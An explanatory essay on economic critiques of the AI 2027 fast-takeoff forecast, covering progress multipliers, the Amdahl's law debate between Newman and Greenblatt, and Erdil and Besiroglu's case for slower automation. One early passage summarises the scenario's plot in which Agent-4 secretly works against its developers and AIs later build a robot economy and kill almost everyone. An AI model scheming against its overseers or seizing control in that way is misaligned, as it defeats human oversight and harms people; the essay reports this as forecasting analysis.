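# Economic bottleneck critiques of AI 2027 and other fast-takeoff forecasts

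## What AI 2027 forecasts and the research speedup it assumes

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows an imaginary American company month by month as its AI systems take over the work of AI research and, in about nine months, go from the level of an excellent programmer to far beyond any human. Forecasters call this period the takeoff. A takeoff of months to a few years counts as fast. Economic critics reply that research, like any other kind of production, needs several inputs, so adding a large amount of machine intelligence helps only so much while the other inputs stay scarce. The strength of this objection depends on how large a speedup the forecasters assume and where they think it comes from.

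Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, worked on it full time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, made the computing and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

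The AI 2027 team thought 2027 the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, which is a weaker claim than even odds of arrival by then, though the title has misled many readers. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, both for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning roughly one chance in five that events move at least that quickly. The group's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did.

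### The scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for the leading AI firm. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than its staff could without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises the pace to three times what the staff could manage without AI. Chinese spies steal a copy of Agent-2 the next month, and the race between China and the United States tightens.

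In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027, which can do all the coding work of its best engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is only part of research. By September, the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It runs about 300,000 copies at roughly fifty times human thinking speed, so each does about a year's thinking every week. Progress is limited to about fifty times the normal pace because OpenBrain lacks the chips to test all the ideas. AI 2027 therefore accounts for bottlenecks and still forecasts enormous speedups.

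OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In one ending, a joint committee of company and government officials votes to carry on. Agent-5 follows in November 2027, and AI 2027 dates superintelligence to December. The AIs later build a robot economy and kill almost everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to build systems it can understand, but takeoff is still fast, and superintelligence comes in April 2028.

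### How the takeoff model works

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain those dates in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, which takes the arrival of Agent-3 in March 2027 as given and estimates how long the rest of the takeoff would take. Someone who expects Agent-3 in 2032 could still accept much of the argument, though not all of it. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), that if full coding automation comes late, progress probably needs more inputs than he thought, so the takeoff should be slower as well.

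The supplement assumes a fixed amount of compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. With no new chips, all the gains must come from better software. The authors expect improved algorithms to yield better AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms again. Runaway progress of this kind, with little growth in compute, is called a software intelligence explosion.

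Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the road into four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. In the full definition, 5 percent of the company's compute must be enough to run thirty such agents per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the top coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and number. The job now includes research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them.
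- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the company's median one, measured on a logarithmic scale.
- Superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

For each gap between milestones, *AI 2027* estimates how long humans alone would need to cross it with the same chips and no help from the new AIs. It gives a 15 percent chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take no time, since the first superhuman coder may already have the missing skills. Otherwise, the median estimate is 4 years. The combined median is about 3.4 years, the figure that the critic Steve Newman uses in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

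The next estimate, 19 years, assumes diminishing returns, so that each equal gain in ability requires the same proportional increase in total research effort. Suppose it takes 10 years of effort to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and 5 more to build one as good as its best. Total effort has then grown by half, from 10 to 15. The next gap is defined as twice as wide, so effort must grow by half twice, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. The authors treat the final gap as about one and a half more jumps of this size, starting from the larger total, and arrive at 95 years. Their 80 percent range for that figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and they think the top of it is too high. Lifland told AXRP that these human-only times were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them.

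All this adds up to more than a century of work, which the progress multiplier compresses into months. The multiplier measures how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it stays well below the speed at which the AIs think. It excludes growth in compute, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of all recent AI progress, so the fourfold figure for Agent-3 means only a doubling of progress overall. The multiplier is also a relative speed. If human researchers would exhaust an approach after ten years, AI-assisted research with a hundredfold multiplier would exhaust it in about 37 days.

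Kokotajlo and Lifland assign research speed multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 to the four milestones. For the superhuman coder, they assume that coding goes about a hundred times faster and estimate how much this speeds up a research group that still has to wait for its experiments. They think the group could concentrate its chips on the most urgent project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they waste a run. Their guesses for these gains multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

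The estimate that an SAR would speed up research 25-fold rests mostly on surveys. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that a tenfold cut in compute would leave them working at 60 percent of their speed. The authors lowered this to 40 percent for the leading companies and extended it to a thirtyfold cut, because researchers who think 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute relative to their thinking speed. They put the remaining pace at 22 percent (their own formula gives 26 percent), which makes such a company about 7 times faster instead of 30. Allowances for extra copies, for every copy matching the best researcher, and for the blind spots that copies share bring the total speedup to 26-fold. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies led to a 24-fold estimate after adjustment. A third method multiplied together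 the individual sources of speedup and produced 417, which the authors rejected as too high. The agreement between the two survey estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since both include the same 2.5-fold allowance for raising everyone to the level of the best, which the authors took from a poll of eight friends and acquaintances.

If the multiplier at the start of each gap holds throughout it, the 3.4-year gap takes about 8 months (3.4 years divided by 5), the 19-year gap about 9 months (19 divided by 25), and the 95-year gap about 5 months (95 divided by 250). The whole takeoff then lasts about 22 months. This calculation leaves out the multiplier of 2,000, which applies only once superintelligence has arrived.

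This simplifies the AI 2027 model, in which the multiplier rises continuously as the AIs improve between milestones. If the multiplier grows from a to b, rising by the same ratio over each equal share of the gap, a gap of H human-only years takes (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years. For the first gap, that is 0.68 × 0.50, or 0.34 years.

| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier, start to end | Time at starting multiplier | Time with rising multiplier |
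|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 | 8 months | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9 months | 3½ months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 2 months |
| Total | about 117 years | | 22 months | 9½ months |

The last column matches the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the start, which is longer than the three medians combined because each gap has a long tail of slow outcomes. The 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted gave longer estimates, with 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second.

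### Why the authors expect so large a speedup

A company can use a better algorithm almost at once on the machines it already owns, while a better chip has to be designed and manufactured before anyone can install it in quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect the software loop to run much faster than any loop that depends on factories. They can point out that software gains have steadily improved what AI models can do with a fixed amount of compute, although some of that improvement comes from training small models to imitate large ones.

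The labour driving this loop would also differ from a human workforce, because a company that has trained one expert AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, at many times human speed and around the clock. Adding researchers helps little when they are all waiting for the same experiment, but the copies can stop useless experiments early, think harder about the design of the next one, and pursue research that needs few chips. Alexander adds, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that even if extra researchers contributed nothing, having the same researchers think faster would surely help. He expects many small gains like these to compound.

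But the forecast speedup depends mostly on research taste. Lifland conceded to AXRP that coding labour can only help so much. In the group's newer model, as he recalled it, even unlimited coding labour would speed research up only about fifteenfold. Better taste multiplies the value of every experiment. A lab whose taste is five times better learns five times as much from the same chips, so skilled researchers matter more when chips are scarce.

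In the poll of eight, the median answer was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by its median researchers, with a factor of about 3.25 coming from better taste in choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that skill levels off at the top of the human range, and they guess that the ceiling is at least a thousand times above the best humans. They assume that a superintelligent AI researcher is as far beyond the best human as two of these gaps between median and best. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, this raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

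The argument is coherent and directly addresses the obvious objection about chips. But it extrapolates a measured difference between people far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it, and the measurement itself was a handful of opinions. AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast relies on intuitive judgment because the evidence cannot settle the matter.

### Three possible brakes

Disputes about the forecast often run together three things that could slow a takeoff.

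Some tasks may be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, any part of the research process that still moves at human speed limits the pace of the whole, however fast the rest becomes.

Compute and data may be scarce. A lab with no human staff would still need chips to run experiments and, for some skills, real-world data. The supply of chips and data does not grow in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

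Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people, can lag far behind invention while companies reorganise their work and regulators reach decisions. A takeoff that needs income, data or factories from the wider economy has to wait for diffusion. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is mostly free of this delay because it happens inside a single company. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that it leaves "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged."

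## Steve Newman's objection from Amdahl's law and the replies

Steve Newman is a software engineer best known for Writely, the web word processor that became Google Docs. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* on the forum LessWrong. He thought AI 2027 was the best-researched argument for an early superintelligence, but explained why he could not believe the speedups it forecast. Newman had written software for 35 years but, as he admitted in comments posted under the name snewman, had never worked on AI. His inexperience is relevant because much of the dispute was about the daily work of an AI company's staff.

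### The arithmetic of slow tasks

Amdahl's law comes from computer design. In symbols,

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where S is the speedup of the whole job, p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI does 90 percent of research work 100 times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then S is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 10.

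The progress multipliers in AI 2027 require almost all of the work to speed up. A multiplier of 25 allows at most 4 percent of the original work to stay at human speed, a multiplier of 250 allows 0.4 percent, and a multiplier of 2,000 allows 0.05 percent, or about one hour in a working year. The true limits are lower, because these figures assume that the rest of the work takes no time. If the accelerated work runs fifty times faster, for example, a 25-fold speedup allows only about 2 percent to stay at human speed. Newman called such forecasts "pricing to perfection". In his experience, programmers often run into Amdahl's law when they are only trying to double a system's speed.

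Newman's example divides AI research into 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. In the example, AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. Ten activities of average size would make up 5 percent of the work and limit the speedup to 20 times.

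The effect on the forecast depends on how much of the work stays slow. The table below caps the multipliers in AI 2027, using the median gaps of 3.4, 19 and 95 years of human work and the multiplier at the start of each gap.

| Share of work left at human speed | Highest possible multiplier | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | No ceiling | 22 months |
| 1 percent | 100 | 2.4 years |
| 4 percent | 25 | 5 years |
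| 10 percent | 10 | 12 years |
| 20 percent | 5 | 23 years |

Newman's ten slow tasks, at 1 percent of the work, would add only about seven months. The takeoff would stretch to twelve years only if slow work made up a tenth of the total and stayed slow throughout. However, AIs that keep improving might learn to do that work too.

Newman expected much of the work to remain unautomated. He thought the forecast reduced AI research to designing, running and analysing experiments, when labs also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He also expected new kinds of work as models moved into fields such as law and business planning, where experts might have to judge the results. A lab that cannot tell good output from bad on a subjective task would struggle to improve its models at that task, whatever else it had automated.

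Newman also distrusted the evidence of AI ability, which came mostly from benchmarks of tidy, self-contained programming tasks. Tasks that are easy to score are probably also easy to train on. His last objection was based on Hofstadter's law, a programmers' joke that projects always overrun, even when the planner has allowed for Hofstadter's law.

### Whether better choices make up for slow work

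Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this. In their supplement, they imagine an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to cap the speedup at two. But if, say, each experiment is also worth five times as much, the lab can make up to ten times the progress.

Newman answered that this works only if progress is the product of two factors, the speed of experiments and how well they are chosen. Research involves many activities, and brilliance at one does not always make up for slowness at another. He also thought that choosing experiments was an advanced skill, which AI would acquire well after it could run them.

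Lifland disagreed about the order. He argued that a coding project that takes a person months has vague goals and few intermediate results that are easy to check, so an AI that could finish one would have overcome much the same training problem that makes less tidy research hard to automate. He also regarded research taste as a fairly general skill, and asked Newman to name parts of it that would not improve together.

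Some later evidence favours Lifland. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it is less relevant to the messy problems that worried Newman most.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the reply that changed Newman's mind. A SAR by definition can do the whole job of the best human researcher, so it must at least match people at any task that could hold research up. It might do Newman's ten lagging activities no better than a person, but it would still do them thirty times faster. The slow 1 percent then shrinks to a thirtieth of 1 percent, and the ceiling on the speedup rises from 100 to 3,000, above the highest multiplier in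 AI 2027.

Greenblatt compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he treated as needing no compute. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than people. He expected progress to go more than 1,000 times faster, and he saw nothing in Newman's argument that applied to AI research but not to this case. AI researchers, however, need chips for their experiments, so Greenblatt argued that if anything holds back a SAR, it has to be compute.

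Newman objected that making AIs faster and more numerous does not help with a job they do badly. A lab with many fast AIs would still need people to choose its experiments if the AIs chose poorly. Greenblatt conceded that this might be true, but said such AIs would not yet be superhuman AI researchers (SARs). He suggested that Newman's real complaint was either that AI 2027 allowed too little time to get from the superhuman coder to the SAR, or that it gave the superhuman coder too large a multiplier.

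Newman accepted this as a fair description. He wrote that 1.5 to 10 years of unassisted human work is unreasonably short for that step if "AI researcher" covers everything that goes into a better model. If the term covers only what people with that job title do, he wrote, the multipliers should be smaller.

One of the AI 2027 authors slightly softened Greenblatt's reading, saying that a SAR could be worse than people at a few activities as long as it still did the best researcher's job thirty times faster overall. By Amdahl's law, at most about 3 percent of the job could then remain at human speed. Lifland explained that the milestones were meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make their systems better at AI research. Lifland considered data collection separate, but was unsure how to treat data that AIs generate themselves.

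The definition also excludes physical work. Another commenter listed data-centre jobs that people have to do by hand, such as laying out networks, testing servers and replacing parts that fail during a training run. Greenblatt's argument therefore rules out lagging tasks as bottlenecks only if a SAR can do them at a computer.

Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt about Amdahl's law and maintained that the forecast already accounted for bottlenecks. But he thought Hofstadter's law was a reasonable criticism, since people who forecast by a method resembling planning probably share planners' optimism. Lifland was less willing to correct for that optimism. His median date for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so extra caution would have made his earlier forecast worse. Greenblatt pointed out that unforeseen problems would also delay human researchers. They would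 therefore lengthen the time humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, but they wouldn't change the multiplier, which is a relative speed.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Greenblatt thought the multipliers in AI 2027 were too high and the human-only gaps somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a slower takeoff than the scenario's, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Newman found this view quite plausible.

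### A company with slower researchers

Greenblatt developed his case further in a guest post for the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that have the same total amount of compute to spend:

- SlowCorp has 800 staff, none of them better than the median at a leading AI company, and one week to work.
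- NormalCorp has 4,000 staff of the usual mixture and one year.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all of them world-class, and fifty years. It stands for a lab with 200,000 AI researchers working at fifty times human speed for a year.

Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least comparable in size, so he expected it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of twentyfold. Someone who is sure that SlowCorp would progress much more slowly than NormalCorp, but doubts that AutomatedCorp would progress much faster, has to explain why the returns to research labour fall off just above the level human labs happen to have reached.

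Several things might explain this. People in large workforces get in each other's way, which Greenblatt allowed for by making SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's fifty times larger. A week is also too short for people to do much, since they need time to get started. And losing its few best researchers may hurt a lab more than raising everyone to their level would help it.

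A more economic explanation is that labs have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Cutting a farm's water to a hundredth of the usual amount would greatly reduce its wheat harvest, but supplying a hundred times the usual amount would hardly increase it. Greenblatt doubted that this made a big difference, because the compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-millionfold in about twelve years, which suggests that progress does not depend on keeping the inputs in a narrow balance. But the leading models also grew enormously over that period, so the number of experiments a lab can run at close to full size may hardly have risen. If progress depends on that number, the farm comparison still applies.

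Greenblatt put a shorter version of the puzzle to Newman, who found it helpful but not decisive. Newman's doubts were about activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. The puzzle leaves those activities out because it compares companies that differ only in their researchers. The tenfold figure for SlowCorp is also a guess, so the thought experiment is more useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions than for measuring a speedup.

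### What Newman withdrew and what remained

In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He had taken the milestones to be narrower than intended. With the broader definitions, he thought he might have to raise his estimate of how long AI would take to reach the milestones.

Newman still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks, where nobody can easily check the result. He was also unsure that labs could gain so much from fairly fixed supplies of compute, real-world data and human experts. He wanted people who had built leading models to list everything the work involved. He conceded that his difficulty in believing the largest multipliers might be a failure of intuition.

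Newman was right to withdraw the claim, but Greenblatt's reply creates a problem for the forecast. It places nearly every hard-to-automate computer task before the SAR milestone, and AI 2027 allows a median of only 3.4 years of human work for the whole step from superhuman coder to SAR. If the step really needs 15 years of human work, and the multiplier stays at 3 because the AIs' abilities are still uneven, it takes five years instead of the eight months implied by 3.4 years of work and a multiplier of 5. Amdahl's law applies fully during this period, since a superhuman coder has by definition mastered only the coding.

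In an earlier discussion, Newman had given a practical reason for caution about this stage. He doubted that he had ever led a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone, even when many of its members were senior. A leader can delegate only a limited amount of work to people who lack judgement and context, and he expected the same limit to apply to cheap, fast AI assistants.

By January 2026, Newman and Greenblatt were co-authors of *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Newman helped lead the drafting. *When AI Builds AI* describes several possibilities, including an "Amdahl's law model", in which progress stays manageable because some research work is hard to automate. In another, the "expanding pie", progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds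 of human work, which is close to Newman's complaint that the forecast oversimplified research. In a third, AI speeds up research so much that labs soon overcome the remaining bottlenecks.

Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence may not settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away results that go against it. If AI automates a large batch of tasks, one side sees the start of an acceleration, while the other suspects that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Newman's comments in 2026 are consistent with this. He considered AI companies' revenue extraordinary for such a young technology but low for systems with such high benchmark scores, and he took the gap as a sign of uneven abilities and slow adoption.

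The forecasters have since allowed for some delays of the kind Newman had in mind. In the 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters also set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations, reasoning that real AI research has many more steps than the model and some may have to happen in sequence. Lifland guessed that data shortages would delay full coding automation a bit.

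In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. He also expected that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. Those conditions exclude most of the messy work on which Newman's remaining objection depends.

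## The case for slower automation across the whole economy

Newman's doubts were about work inside an AI lab, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask when AI will be able to do everything people now do remotely, in any job. Both made forecasts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, before founding a company together. They expect full automation of remote work to take decades, and they think explosive progress will come only after AI has taken over much of the economy's ordinary work.

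Both expect AI eventually to raise economic growth to many times today's rate, so neither is a sceptic about AI in the usual sense. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only 0.7 percent to output over ten years. Erdil argued that Acemoglu had counted the tasks existing systems could help with and ignored everything future ones would learn to do.

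### The forecast from revenue

Three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. Erdil first estimated the value of that work. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up a quarter of the world economy, so simple scaling gives $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

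He then asked when AI revenue would reach that level, using the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as his measure. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would get there in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown linearly, by about $20 billion annualised each quarter. At that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic. He also cited internet companies as a precedent for a sudden slowdown, since their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but after inflation has doubled at most twice since 2000. As a compromise, he assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue.

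Erdil wrote that the exact figure hardly mattered, because any slowdown at all would push the date out by decades. The arithmetic does not support this. Nvidia's revenue was then about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest depend heavily on how sharply growth slows:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
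| 10 percent | 10 years |
| 20 percent | 15 years |
| 30 percent | 26 years |

So far, AI companies' revenue growth has sped up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold, so combined growth may slow once Anthropic can't take any more market share. Todd also doubts that there is enough compute to sustain Anthropic's pace. One year of fast growth can't refute a twenty-year forecast, and these figures are for AI companies rather than Nvidia, but they do make Erdil's faster scenario more likely. He gave a 30 percent chance that remote work would be fully automated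 within ten years, which is roughly what would happen if growth never slowed.

The $20 trillion threshold is also open to question. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the wages it replaced, its sellers would earn only $2 trillion, which would take over three fewer revenue doublings to reach. The threshold depends on AI labour being expensive at first, which Erdil argues for separately.

### How much compute a digital workforce needs

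Erdil assumes that AI workers will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people they replace. If chips keep improving at the present rate, in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second. That is about ten times the compute of eight billion human brains, which Erdil estimates at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, the equivalent of four million brains.

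This is a rough guide at best. The futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would eliminate the tenfold margin. But Erdil counts all the brains in the world, and most people do not work remotely, so automating remote work may take less compute than his comparison implies. Todd's figures also suggest that AI may need less compute than a brain does. He estimates that one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5, while Erdil equates an H100 with a single brain. But GPT-5 could not do every remote job, and Erdil expects the harder jobs to take far more compute.

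Erdil's reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but arithmetic ability has had almost no time to evolve, so computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil estimates that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation, and that OpenAI's Deep Research agent is less than ten times faster at online research. He expects agents to become slower and more expensive as tasks get longer and messier. He also noted that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, close to world economic output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release even though the models had improved enormously.

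The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the related worry that the cost of running agents may be rising faster than the length of the tasks they can finish, which would make the best agents less competitive with people even as their test results improve. On short coding tasks, at least, agents remain very cheap. Todd estimates that an AI agent can do an hour's worth of human coding for about 30 cents, compared with $30 for a person.

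METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI can do on its own, studied a harder kind of work using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Accounts given to METR by two of the most active contributors suggest that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

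METR had AI agents try to beat the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend around $10,000. When METR reran the programs from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The best expenditure horizon was about $3,000, while people had put about $250,000 of effort into the contest by then. The agents found some quick gains cheaply and then stopped finding more, as Erdil would predict.

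The comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because METR counted only labour in the human contributors' costs, whereas experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' bills. METR answers that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizon, because the agents' progress had levelled off. A more serious limitation is that METR tested agents working alone, while people usually work with AI. The result may also soon be out of date. Some older models had a horizon of zero, and The Decoder points out that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

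### Automation first, explosive growth later

Erdil and Besiroglu described the path they expect in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and law, and the growth of cities. He expects AI to need just as many accompanying changes. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote task by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

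Besiroglu supported his date with a rough count of abilities. Over about a decade, the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had acquired one major ability about every three years, first complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning. Remote work might require several more, such as keeping a long project on track and making full use of images and sound. But he saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and chip factories took up a substantial share of world output. If abilities kept arriving at the same rate relative to compute, that growth would bring only one more.

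Patel objected that the latest abilities had required little extra compute. Turning a language model into a chatbot or a reasoning model had taken perhaps 1 percent of the compute already used to train it. Besiroglu replied that this was true only because of years of earlier work on chips, data and training methods, and that a reasoning model would have looked impossible in 2015. He said he would change his mind considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion, but not if it reached $100 billion, because he already gave that about a 40 percent chance.

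In their account, AI gradually takes over ordinary jobs. The income pays for more chips, factories and power stations, and widespread use produces data on skills that are hard to learn from internet text. Growth becomes explosive only after this. Patel suggested a shortcut in which AIs build a self-expanding city of robot factories in the desert. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software intelligence explosion, but said the city could not be small because chip production alone draws on materials and suppliers worldwide.

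Erdil thinks that researchers simulated in a single data centre cannot replace this wider growth, partly because the need to run experiments limits algorithmic progress. He gives only about a 10 percent chance that, in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster than now for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He admits his arguments are "not very strong". If they fail, he considers a software explosion about as likely as not.

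Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* adds that AI companies should earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. Research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and the country spends about twenty times more on labour in general than on research labour. Research jobs also involve more than reasoning. Epoch AI judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI can do the other eight, it should be able to do most other jobs too.

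This argument is less persuasive against *AI 2027* than it first appears, because AI researchers do most of their work at a computer. A company racing its rivals also has a reason to automate its own research even when customers would pay more for something else, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* draws the same contrast between a superintelligence that emerges from an isolated lab and progress that depends on repeated trials in the real world.

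The AI 2027 team's milestones reflect its focus on AI labs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach that point while most other firms had barely changed, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. The main disagreement is over whether AI will master an AI researcher's job well before it masters most other remote jobs.

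### A model of the investment loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the feedback between automation and investment. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. Training with more compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and the remaining compute runs digital workers that do them. These workers raise output, part of which funds further investment. With Epoch AI's assumptions, annual investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, and growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent. Most tasks become automatable within two decades.

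The model shows how powerful the loop could be once it is running, but is a poor guide to when it will start. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single planner makes all the investment decisions for everyone's benefit, which leaves out rivalry between AI companies. The model also omits data and assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task. Because the planner foresees the rewards, it invests enormous sums at once. A later article by Epoch AI reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, from the podcast Empiricrafting, notes that the model's default settings produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027. Real investors have been far more cautious. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, American investment in AI data centres and equipment was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its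 earlier share.

Erdil and Besiroglu now work on speeding up automation. In 2025 they founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch AI researcher. The company builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI labs. A model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug, and the environment grades the result so that the lab can use the grade in training. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Besiroglu described the aim as "to fully automate work", beginning with software. Patel is one of the investors. If Mechanize succeeds, it may weaken its founders' case for slower automation, because labs that can teach a skill in simulation have less need to wait for data from the wider economy.

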